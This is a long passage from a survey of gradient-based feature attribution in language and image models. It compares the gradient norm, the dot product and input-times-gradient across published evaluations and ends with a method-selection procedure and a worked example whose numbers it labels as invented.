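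### What readers learn from the scores

Yin and Neubig then asked whether the scores help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text, two candidate words and sometimes an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with the ordinary dot product and 65.6% with the contrastive one. Yin and Neubig left out the gradient norm, partly because it gives no direction and partly because it had matched the grammar less well. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gradient norm or the dot product helps readers more.

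A larger experiment, reported by Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, included both methods. They trained BERT on IMDB film reviews and on AG-News stories, then took 100 correctly classified texts from each dataset. Crowd workers saw only the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 top-scored words, with dots in place of the rest. Five workers guessed each text's label, and the text counted as recognised if the correct label got more votes than any other answer. The overall score is a weighted average of the percentages recognised, with more weight on the shorter lists, which are harder.

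| Method | Film reviews, 5 words | Film reviews, overall | News, 5 words | News, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 42.9 | 46 | 64.1 |
| Raw gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 65 | 72.9 |
| Input-times-gradient | 46 | 52.1 | 61 | 71.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 82.3 | 79 | 82.0 |

Lu and colleagues report that the raw gradient and integrated gradients did significantly better than random on both datasets, but input-times-gradient, DeepLIFT and LIME did not. DeepLIFT's failure is hardly independent evidence, because its top 40 words on film reviews overlapped 87% with those of input-times-gradient.

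They do not say how they reduced each vector to one score. They used the software library Captum with its default settings, which take absolute values for the plain gradient but keep the signs for input-times-gradient. If they then summed each vector's components, they compared the L1 gradient norm with the signed dot product, and the result matches the other evidence on BERT.

Words can score well on this test because they mean something to people, whether or not BERT relied on them. The problem is clear in Lu and colleagues' extra experiment on misclassified texts. They again counted how often workers recovered the true label, even though a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should often lead readers to the wrong label.

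### The "Flip" phenomenon

Readers sometimes did worse when shown more words. Lu and colleagues use the term "Flip" for cases where workers label a text correctly from a short list of words but incorrectly from a longer one. For one negative review, workers chose the right label when shown the top 5 or 10 words selected by integrated gradients, but the wrong label when shown 20 or more, perhaps because the longer lists included "well".

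On film reviews, 54 of the 100 texts flipped with input-times-gradient, 31 with the raw gradient, 28 with integrated gradients and 42 with random scores. On news, the figures were 28, 29, 15 and 19, in the same order. These counts partly reflect accuracy. If a method's lists are right about half the time, many texts will flip by chance, because one list for a text may be right and another wrong.

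Lu and colleagues conclude that flips make attribution less reliable for text than for images. A single word can reverse the apparent meaning of a review, whereas someone who recognises a cat from a few pixels will almost always still recognise it when shown more. The argument is reasonable, but they support it with an example image rather than a count of flips in images.

### When the sign matters

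A signed score that ranks supporting words first should prevent some of these flips, because words that oppose the label appear only at the end of the list. Input-times-gradient produced more flips than random scores on both datasets, so any signs in its scores did not give readers this protection.

Readers often don't need a sign to find a decisive token. The crowd workers saw no signs, and they could still tell which class the word "poor" suggested. But they were relying on what the word means to people, and a classifier might have learned something else. For a word such as "Kolstad", readers can't tell which class it favours unless the method gives a sign.

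The sign matters most when a text contains strong evidence on both sides, or when someone wants to know why a model made a mistake. Poerner and colleagues examined cases where their networks predicted the wrong number (singular or plural) for a verb. In these cases, the top score should fall on a noun with the wrongly predicted number. It did so in 9% to 19% of cases for the gradient norm, 34% to 46% for the dot product, and about 12% for random scores. An unsigned score can easily be highest on the true subject, because that noun also has a strong effect, but in the opposite direction.

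The reliability of the dot product's sign depends on the model and on how noisy its gradient is. The sign was useful on Poerner and colleagues' small networks but mostly wrong on Ding and Koehn's large LSTM. On that LSTM and on the Transformer, averaging over 30 noisy copies of the input gave the right sign in 78% to 99% of cases, but took about 30 times as much computation as a single gradient.

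## Image models, and why their results differ from text

Much of the argument over multiplying the gradient by the input comes from research on images, where attribution methods score each pixel and display the scores as a map. Maps made with input-times-gradient tend to look better than maps of the raw gradient, which helped to make the method popular, but later experiments suggested that their appearance was misleading. Text researchers adopted both the recommendation to multiply and the warning about it, although neither came from tests on text.

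### Sharper maps

Raw-gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled. In a photograph of a camera used by Sundararajan and colleagues, most of the pixels with large gradients lie outside the camera. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph, by an amount too small to see in total, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed a great deal, even though the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Much of the speckle may therefore be local variation with no bearing on the prediction.

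Smilkov and colleagues agree that multiplying the gradient by the pixel values gives simpler and sharper maps, but point out that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. Suppose the derivative is 0.5 on both sides of an edge between black (0) and white (1). The gradient map is flat there, but the product jumps from 0 to 0.5, so the multiplied map shows an edge that comes only from the pixel values.

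Multiplying by the input can also hide pixels that matter. If 0 stands for black and a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the multiplied map can never highlight the ball. Smilkov and colleagues still think the product is reasonable for someone who wants each pixel's contribution to the total, so they show their maps with and without the multiplication.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) later repeated the claim about sharpness when introducing input-times-gradient for language models in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, but a list of token scores has no visual sharpness to improve. Their formula sums the squares of the products, so it ranks tokens by the product norm.

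### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing which pixels matter. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, working from the output back towards the input, and compared the new maps with the original. In a second version, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

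The raw gradient's maps changed substantially in both tests, so it passed. Guided backpropagation failed because randomising the weights left its maps almost the same. The result for input-times-gradient was mixed. In its map of a bird for the image classifier Inception v3, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar to the original. But when the scores kept their signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

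A short calculation shows how one method can produce both results. Let x be a pixel's value, g its derivative before the scrambling and g′ its derivative afterwards, and suppose g and g′ are unrelated random numbers centred on zero. The scores xg and xg′ have the same sign only half the time, so their correlation across the image is zero. But their sizes, |x||g| and |x||g′|, share the factor |x|, so pixels with large values tend to get large scores, positive or negative, both times. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the derivatives follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the logarithms of the two sizes is about 0.45, compared with zero for the raw gradient.

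Adebayo and colleagues made a similar check by multiplying a fixed image by random vectors. They found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially for images such as handwritten digits, where most pixels are zero.

The surviving outline is a good reason not to judge multiplied maps by eye, but it doesn't show that the raw gradient ranks pixels better. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identified two problems with using the test to rank methods, one of which is that it favors noisy maps. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity partly with SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. Binder and colleagues proved that a method that produces random, unrelated maps gets a very low SSIM, which counts as a very good result. Raw gradients are noisy, so they may pass partly for this reason.

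The other problem is that a randomised network can keep some of its original behaviour. ResNet-34 is an image classifier with connections that carry signals past each group of layers. Randomising one of its layers left its scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay partly the same too.

Binder and colleagues then tested faithfulness more directly, by replacing patches of an image with patches from a blurred copy and measuring the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the raw gradient, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients. This reversed the result of the scrambling test, where the raw gradient did much better than guided backpropagation.

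### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the retraining test that Madsen and colleagues later adapted for text. Hooker and colleagues replaced the highest-scored pixels of every image with the average colour, trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. They used a ResNet-50 classifier and three datasets: general photographs (ImageNet), food and birds.

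Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original ImageNet network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance, since the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify them.

The raw gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random scores, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three differed by only 3.6 percentage points on ImageNet, 4.2 on birds and 5.2 on food. The study didn't include input-times-gradient, so its only evidence about multiplying by the input comes from integrated gradients, which also averages gradients along a path.

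When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking the pixels, all three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring removes the scores' signs but keeps their order by size, so the worse-than-random results appear to come from ranking signed scores. The sign of an image gradient often depends on colour. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a ball classifier, which would have a negative gradient for a dark ball on a bright background and a positive one for a white ball on a dark background. A signed ranking would put the dark ball last, however important it was. As with the signed gradient mean on BERT, the poor result was at least partly due to how the gradients were turned into a ranking.

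Two other methods, which compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed gradients, did worse than random and often worse than a single gradient. In Ding and Koehn's grammar tests, however, averaging signed gradients greatly improved the dot product.

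A later paper, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023), found that the retraining test has its own bias. It compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. Removing half of the pixels, scattered across the image, left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a single rectangle covering half of the image left it with 28%. By this test, removing the rectangle looks like a much better attribution method, even though neither choice of pixels depends on the model being explained.

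They then blurred the maps that real attribution methods had produced. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the test result in 76 of 81 comparisons. A second filter, which gives each pixel the highest score nearby, improved the result in 74. Maps that pick out solid regions evidently do better on this test. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two most successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Those two methods may therefore have done better partly because of the shape of the regions they removed.

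### Images with a known answer

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the raw gradient by training two new networks, one on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients and one on images that kept only the pixels with the smallest. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the first network should be more accurate. They ranked pixels by the gradient's magnitude, so wrong signs can't affect this test.

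For ordinary ResNets trained on photographs from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the first network was less accurate whenever it kept under 40% of the pixels. The test gave the expected result for a simpler network trained on pictures of house numbers and for networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to cause errors. The shape of the regions could also affect this test, because pixels with large gradients may be scattered differently from those with small gradients.

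Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered for the label. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a fixed square pattern in the other, with the halves in random order. Only the digit determines the label. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern hardly ever changed a prediction, so the networks relied on the digit. Their raw gradients still highlighted both halves. When the digit was always in the top half, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

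They call this problem feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They proved that it can occur on a simplified dataset in a network with one very wide hidden layer. In the simplest version, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are 0. The gradient can have the same size at all of the first five positions, so it can't identify the position that held the evidence.

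Multiplying by the input would solve the problem completely in this case, because a zero input means there is no evidence at that position. The product is zero at the four empty positions and non-zero at the one that holds the label. In BlockMNIST, the irrelevant pattern also has white strokes, so multiplying would remove the gradient that leaks onto the black background but not the gradient that leaks onto those strokes.

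Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used a similar design and got a different result. They joined two photographs in random order, one from each of two groups of objects, and took the label from the first group's photograph. After they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on these pairs, the raw gradient maps highlighted only the relevant photograph. They show only a few maps, and their network, images and training all differ from those of Shah and colleagues, so it isn't clear what prevented the leakage.

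Yona and Greenfeld mainly wanted to question the scrambling test. In an ordinary image of a digit, the digit is the only object, so even an untrained network may produce a map that highlights it. That map resembles the trained network's map because both correctly highlight the digit. When Yona and Greenfeld used tasks where trained and untrained networks should highlight different things, guided backpropagation passed the test it had failed before.

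Varying the position of the evidence doesn't always seem to cause feature leakage. Bastings and colleagues planted their tokens at random positions, and the gradient norm still found them reliably on BERT. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) argue in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?* that sensitivity and importance are different. In their experiments, gradients did not necessarily find the features that were important to a prediction, which further supports the conclusion that gradients can miss what matters.

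### The scrambling test on text

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the scrambling test on an Inception network for images and a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film-review sentences. They used integrated gradients with and without the usual final multiplication.

On images, maps made without the multiplier looked random once the third layer from the top was scrambled. Maps made with the multiplier did not, and their SSIM with the original was almost twice as high. On text, the scores changed just as much with the multiplier as without it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that the multiplier carries the structure of an image into its map but has little effect on text. They suggest that the effect on text is small because embedding dimensions have no comparable structure, the multipliers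 vary little, and positive and negative scores cancel when the dimensions are summed.

The results from Kokhlikyan and colleagues support a narrower conclusion, because their main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Cosine similarity takes signs into account, and Adebayo and colleagues had already found that multiplied image maps lose their similarity once signs count. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also report rank correlation for both images and text. It was close to zero on images after the first layer was scrambled, with or without the multiplication, and its median was close to zero on text. The difference between images and text therefore largely disappears when both are compared with the same measure.

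Another problem is that the unmultiplied scores on text were probably little more than rounding error, which would look random whether or not the model was scrambled. To get one score per token, the researchers added up the components of the averaged gradient, which amounts to taking a signed mean. Just before BERT's first layer normalisation, those components should add up to zero. This fits the published example, "it is such a fantastic movie", where the number printed beside the token scores, apparently their total, is 4.339 with the multiplication and 0.00000024 without it. Using the gradient norm would have avoided this cancellation.

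### Black pixels and missing tokens

Results for images and text may differ because a pixel value of zero is a real colour. It is black, or grey if the software has shifted the scale so that the average colour is zero, and every image dataset contains such pixels. An ordinary language model never encounters a zero embedding. Zhang and colleagues describe a black image as the usual reference input for vision and say that text has no clearly defined equivalent.

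This explanation works well for digits on a black background, where a zero pixel usually means that there is no stroke. It works less well for photographs, where black pixels can be part of an object, such as a black ball. Grey pixels are common in photographs, but a network may not have been trained on any photograph with most of its pixels turned grey. In Hooker and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary image network's accuracy on such pictures fell to 0.5%. They argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way, which is also the main objection to the zero embedding.

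A poor reference is probably only part of the problem on text. On BERT's planted pairs, the gradient norm still outperformed integrated gradients even with a mask token as the reference.

### One number or hundreds

A greyscale pixel has one value and one derivative, so the dot product and the product norm differ at most in sign. If two pixels are equally bright, multiplying the gradient by the input can't change which one has the larger score. A token's embedding has hundreds of components, so the dot product also depends on the angle between the embedding and the gradient.

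This explanation fits BERT, where the dot product does much worse than the product norm in removal tests. It doesn't fit the planted-shortcut tests on LSTMs, where the dot product usually won even though the embeddings also have many dimensions.

The difference between three dimensions and hundreds also matters less than it seems to. The variance of log |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between the embedding and the gradient, measures how much that angle disturbs a ranking by absolute score. If the two point in random directions, the variance is 0 for one dimension, 1.0 for three and 1.23 for 768. The angle could therefore disturb a ranking of colour pixels nearly as much as a ranking of tokens, if each pixel's three products are added together and its colour and gradient are unrelated. Some image studies, such as that of Shah and colleagues, avoid the problem by ranking every colour value separately.

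### How much the inputs vary in size

Pixel values range from zero to the maximum, so multiplying by them can completely reorder an image's scores. If all the embeddings in a text had the same length, multiplying by that length wouldn't change the order of the scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say the multipliers in text have a small variance, but they don't report embedding lengths.

In the calculation for scrambled networks, the gradient is random, so the dot product behaves like the score of a single pixel whose value is the length of the embedding. If embedding lengths vary by about 20%, the logarithms of the absolute scores before and after scrambling have a correlation of about 0.03, compared with 0.45 for pixels with evenly spread values. Low variation in length could therefore explain why text scores reflect little of the input, even without cancellation between dimensions.

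The product norm should behave very differently. The length of a random vector with 768 components hardly varies, so if every token's gradient came from the same distribution, differences in embedding length would largely determine the ranking. With the same 20% variation, the correlation before and after scrambling would be above 0.9. Gradients in a real scrambled network would vary more between tokens, which would lower the correlation. But a text method that uses the product norm could well fail the test as multiplied image maps do, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues' experiment would not have revealed this because it added up signed scores.

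Indirect evidence suggests that embedding lengths vary enough to matter. Zaman and Belinkov's rankings by embedding length agreed well between sentences and their translations, which could not happen if all the lengths were equal. But the gradient norm and the product norm give similar results in most removal tests, so the lengths probably vary less than the gradients do. Measuring the lengths directly would be easy, since it requires only the model's embedding table.

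### What the tests reward

Some of the apparent disagreement between images and text comes from how the methods are tested. A viewer who prefers sharp maps will favour multiplying the gradient by the input, while the scrambling test favours noisy maps such as the raw gradient's. Neither test shows which method finds the pixels the network used.

The retraining test is the closest match between the two fields, and its results differ less when both use unsigned scores. On photographs, Hooker and colleagues' main results kept the signs, and raw gradients did worse than random scores. When they removed the signs, raw gradients did slightly better than random. On text, Madsen and colleagues used unsigned scores and found that both the gradient and the dot product beat random masking on all eight datasets with RoBERTa.

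The remaining gap may reflect how redundant images are. Removing scattered pixels loses little information, even if those pixels were important to the original network. In a short review, a few words may hold most of the evidence. The text experiment also recomputed the scores after every round of masking, which helps reveal redundant evidence, while the image experiment computed them only once.

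### Separating domain from architecture

Most image studies used convolutional networks, and most recent text studies used transformers, so the two sets of results differ in both data and architecture. Kokhlikyan and colleagues' experiment also changes both at once. The table arranges the evidence to separate these two factors.

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and recurrent networks | The raw gradient and input-times-gradient both lost clearly to guided backpropagation in Binder and colleagues' patch test | The dot product usually won with planted tokens, mixed documents and verb agreement in small networks; the gradient norm won in Atanasova and colleagues' removal test |
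| Transformers | Input-times-gradient beat random scores, 37.0 to 26.9, in Mehri and colleagues' removal test, which did not include the raw gradient | The gradient norm usually beat the dot product on BERT and RoBERTa, and was close to the product norm on larger models |

The kind of data can't explain everything, since the better method changed between the LSTM and BERT on the same planted tokens (text column). Architecture can't explain everything either, because the better method for convolutional networks and LSTMs depends on the test (top right cell).

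There is a theoretical reason to expect architecture to matter. Attention and layer normalisation stop input-times-gradient scores from adding up to the model's output. Mehri and colleagues prove that the scores do add up to the output in ordinary convolutional networks, once the sum also includes each bias term multiplied by its gradient.

But attributions can add up to the right total and still give a poor ranking, as they did for Atanasova and colleagues' convolutional text classifier. Input-times-gradient also did poorly in Binder and colleagues' image tests, where it should have an advantage in theory. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path, did no better on image transformers, scoring 36.6 in the removal test compared with 37.0 for input-times-gradient.

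The table's evidence is weaker for image models than for text models. For convolutional networks, studies that compare the raw gradient with input-times-gradient mostly show that both perform poorly, and reveal little about which is better. For image transformers, the raw gradient's result is missing, so we can't tell from the available figures whether multiplying by the input helped.

That missing comparison would be particularly useful because a vision transformer splits a picture into patches that can be as large as token embeddings. A common patch size is 16 by 16 pixels in three colours, which gives 768 numbers, as many as a token embedding in the small version of BERT. A researcher could rank the patches by gradient norm, dot product and product norm, then repeat the test on a convolutional network with the same patches. If the dot product did badly on both networks, the number of dimensions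 would be a likely cause. If it did badly only on the transformer, the architecture would be the better explanation.

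## How to choose a method when the answer is unknown

Outside an experiment, a developer has no planted token to check the scores against. The gradient norm and the dot product often rank the same tokens differently, and every other way of checking them requires an assumption. Using removal tests means assuming that the model still works properly on the altered text. Comparing scores with human judgement means assuming that the model processes text as people do, and planting shortcuts means assuming that natural shortcuts behave similarly. The developer therefore has to choose partly by argument, then test as much of that argument as possible on the model in question.

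### How practitioners handle disagreement

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Most counted a difference in the top features, their order or their signs as a disagreement. Nearly all thought that score sizes can't be compared across methods.

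The researchers then measured disagreement on an LSTM that sorts news stories by topic. They compared the top 11 words from each method, about a quarter of an average text. The raw gradient and input-times-gradient shared 61% of these words, while two random lists would share about 25%. The methods were clearly related, but they still differed on about four of the 11 words.

In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicts a criminal defendant's risk score from seven features. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and input-times-gradient 7.0%. KernelSHAP estimates each feature's effect by removing many combinations of features. Participants' reasons were mostly that one method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit data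 in tables (23%). Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model.

Only the last of these approaches uses evidence about the model. But two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since a token can have a large gradient norm and contribute little. Agreement can also be uninformative. The dot product and integrated gradients had the same precision on BERT's planted tokens, probably because layer normalisation made them almost the same calculation.

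*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree more, and lets the developer control how much they disagree. This could make a model easier to explain, but it also changes the model, so it can't show which method explained the original model correctly.

### Choosing by the kind of change

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods all fit a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on altered versions of the input. They trace disagreement between the methods to how each one alters the input. The methods also differ in how they measure the fit.

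The raw gradient describes how a model responds to random noise added to its input, in the limit of very small noise. SmoothGrad uses noise of a fixed size. Integrated gradients multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, and input-times-gradient does the same with numbers just below 1. In a language model with a zero reference, input-times-gradient describes what happens when all the embeddings shrink slightly together. It describes the effect of removing embeddings only if the model stays roughly linear as they shrink to zero.

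Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If a linear explanation fits the network well on one set of altered inputs, there is always another set on which its error is at least as large as the gap between the network and the best linear model over all inputs. Unless the network is itself linear, it is therefore pointless to look for the best explanation without specifying which input changes matter.

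The experiments used tables of numbers, such as national statistics for predicting life expectancy. The researchers altered the features that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the prediction changed. Input-times-gradient and integrated gradients were among the best methods when features were replaced with zero, while the raw gradient and SmoothGrad were the best when noise was added.

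A sensible rule is to choose the method whose alterations resemble the changes one cares about, but this doesn't guarantee that the method will predict those changes well. Masking a token is much closer to setting its embedding to zero than to adding noise, yet the gradient norm beat the dot product in most masking tests on BERT and RoBERTa.

Han and colleagues add a second criterion, that an explanation of a linear network should return the network's weights. The raw gradient meets this criterion. Input-times-gradient doesn't, because it returns each weight multiplied by its input, and they correct this by dropping the multiplication. But someone who wants to know how much each of two investments contributed to a total needs the multiplied version. The criterion applies only to questions about sensitivity, so it can't be used to decide whether to measure sensitivity or contribution.

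Their advice also covers text only partly. They say that none of the eight methods suits discrete inputs and that users should design a new one. Embeddings are continuous, but a real edit swaps one token for another, which is a discrete change. The first-order estimate for a substitution, which uses the difference between two real embeddings, comes closer to what they recommend, although it still relies on the gradient at one point.

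### When scores that add up are no better than guessing

A common argument for integrated gradients is that its scores add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this property can make scores useless for some questions. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

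One theorem concerns a user who wants to choose between two descriptions of how a model behaves near an input, for example whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. If the class of models is flexible enough to include simple piecewise-linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are, no rule based on a complete and linear score is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

A complete attribution method can give a feature the same score whether a small increase in it would raise or lower the output. Suppose the output depends on one feature t, with the reference at t = 0 and the real input at t = 1. The functions f(t) = t and h(t) = 3t − 2t² both go from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But at t = 1, f has a slope of 1 and h has a slope of −1. The score depends on the function's values at the two endpoints,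 so it doesn't measure the slope at the input, which is what the user asked about.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP. It doesn't cover the raw gradient or, on ordinary networks, input-times-gradient, because their scores generally don't add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is more than the theorem shows.

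Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the raw gradient always detects whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. Reducing a token's gradient to its norm keeps this ability, since the norm is zero only when every component is zero. The dot product of the gradient and the input can miss a response because positive and negative products can cancel. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer the gradient norm when the question is only whether a model is locally sensitive at a token.

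The gradient won't necessarily work well on larger changes. The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables and images, but didn't test text. When they changed features by up to 10% of their range, integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing. The raw gradient sometimes did better on simple tables, but on images every method they tested was about as good as guessing.

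One objection is that the theorem concerns the worst case over a whole class of models, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. The experiments weaken this objection for tables and images. For text, however, integrated gradients found planted tokens far more often than random scores did, so it has some use in practice. A stronger objection is that nobody should use a complete score to find a local slope. In the example above, 1 is the correct difference between the output and its value at the reference.

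*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues more broadly that explanations of single predictions reveal nothing tangible about a model unless the model is known to be simple or the explanation is known to be stable for nearby inputs. This applies to the raw gradient too, because a function's slope at one point doesn't limit what the function does a short distance away. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model many times on altered inputs. For text, that means replacing tokens, so the choice of replacement matters.

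### How the replacement changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty (*ICE*, 2026) tested how much the replacement matters on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens a method scored highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. They did the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. A method's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50% is chance.

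In one example, a model gives the label "positive" a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" and 0.50 for an empty text. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72 if the other words are deleted and 0.61 if they are replaced with other tokens. Deletion therefore preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the original signal, while replacement preserves 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

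The researchers compared attention weights, used as token scores, with a gradient method. Sometimes the type of replacement changed which method looked better.

| Model and task | What happens to the other tokens | Attention, win rate | Gradient, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | Deleted | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, sentence pairs | Replaced from other texts | 42.6% | 83.4% |
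| GPT-2, film-review sentences | Deleted | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-2, film-review sentences | Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 12.9% | 22.0% |

These are among the largest differences. Changing from deletion to replacement moved attention's win rate across 55%, the threshold for positive evidence, in five of the 28 combinations of model and English task. Deletion usually gave slightly higher win rates on short texts, but replacement usually gave higher ones on full film reviews.

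Comparing with random sets matters even more for the gradient. With deletion, its win rate was below 50% in 14 of the 28 combinations. In some sentences it gave the top scores to opening words such as "a" and missed "gorgeous". Six of those 14 results are within five points of 50%, which is about the margin of error, so they are better described as no different from chance. Basu and Chakraborty don't specify how they turned gradients into token scores, so these results can't show whether the norm or the dot product was responsible for the poor results.

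The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the replacement. On the sentence-pair task, the gradient's win rate with GPT-2 ranged from 14.7% to 68.6% across three prompts. But GPT-2 chose the right answer out of three only about a third of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve, so it may have had no real method for the scores to reflect. A developer should check that a model can do a task before trying to explain how.

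The study also gives a reason not to choose the explanation that best matches intuition. For three models on the sentence pairs, the win rate had no detectable correlation with the overlap between the top-scored tokens and the words people had marked.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two types of replacement and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. They support this with a handful of clear cases, including four sentences where the gradient had obviously picked the wrong word and both types gave a win rate of zero. But agreement is weaker evidence than it appears if both replacements disturb the model similarly.

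### What to report

Each result depends on many choices, so a reader needs to know what they were. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist based on five of them: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference input, the path from the reference to the real input, the kind of alteration that counts as local, and any rule for passing scores back through the layers. They accept that a score can depend on its reference, but object to leaving the reference unstated or presenting the scores as the only correct ones.

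For the gradient norm and the dot product, this list of five also needs the rule for combining an embedding's dimensions and the layer at which the input begins, because both can change the ranking. The table applies the combined list.

| Choice to report | Gradient norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Logit, log-probability or a difference between two outputs | The same options |
| Layer | Needed, because normalisation changes the gradient's length | Needed, because the score can cancel just before normalisation |
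| Reference | None | Zero vector, mask token or another embedding |
| Change described | A small move of the embedding in any direction | A move to the reference, estimated from the slope at the real input |
| Combining rule | L1 or L2 norm | Signed sum or its absolute value |
| Backward pass | Ordinary or modified | Ordinary or modified |

A claim about how much each input contributes also requires checking the sizes of the scores, because a method can rank inputs well and still get the sizes of their effects wrong, as attribution patching did. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure for this called infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores and the actual change.

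### A procedure

The following steps combine this advice with the planted-shortcut design of Bastings and colleagues.

1. Write down the question. The gradient norm suits a search for tokens to which the output is sensitive. The dot product suits an estimate of contribution relative to a stated reference. If the question is whether a token counts for or against a label, the gradient norm can't answer it.
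2. Choose the output, the combining rule and the layer before looking at any scores. For a model like BERT, take both the embedding and the gradient just after the first layer normalisation, where the dot product doesn't have to cancel.
3. Plant a shortcut that resembles the suspected one in a copy of the model, and confirm that the copy relies on it.
4. Compare the gradient norm, the dot product and random scores on several copies trained with different random seeds, which set the starting weights of new layers and the order of the training data.
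5. Apply the better method to the original model. Replace its top tokens in at least two ways, and replace randomly chosen tokens for comparison.
6. Report where the methods disagree and which top tokens the replacements failed to confirm.

Several retrained copies of the model are necessary because equally accurate copies can rely on different words. If "filthy" and "stained" nearly always appear together, one copy may depend mostly on "filthy" and another on "stained". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. A change in ranking between copies may therefore reflect a real difference between the models rather than a fault in the method.

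### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned BERT to classify hotel reviews as positive or negative. She suspects that it has learned to associate some place names with a label, but she doesn't know which names. The figures in this example are invented.

She wants to find which tokens affect the output before learning the direction of their effect. She chooses the negative logit minus the positive logit as the output. To plant a shortcut, she picks two town names already in the model's vocabulary and adds them to some extra training reviews. Reviews with one name are always labeled "negative" and reviews with the other are always labeled "positive", regardless of the review's content. She trains five copies of the model on this data. In test reviews whose wording suggests the opposite label, the copies predict the town name's label 99% of the time.

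The reviews average 40 tokens, so random scores should put the planted name first in about 2.5% of them.

| Token score | Planted name ranked first, average | Lowest copy | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5% | 2% | 3% |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 88% | 81% | 94% |
| Dot product, signed towards the predicted label | 41% | 19% | 66% |
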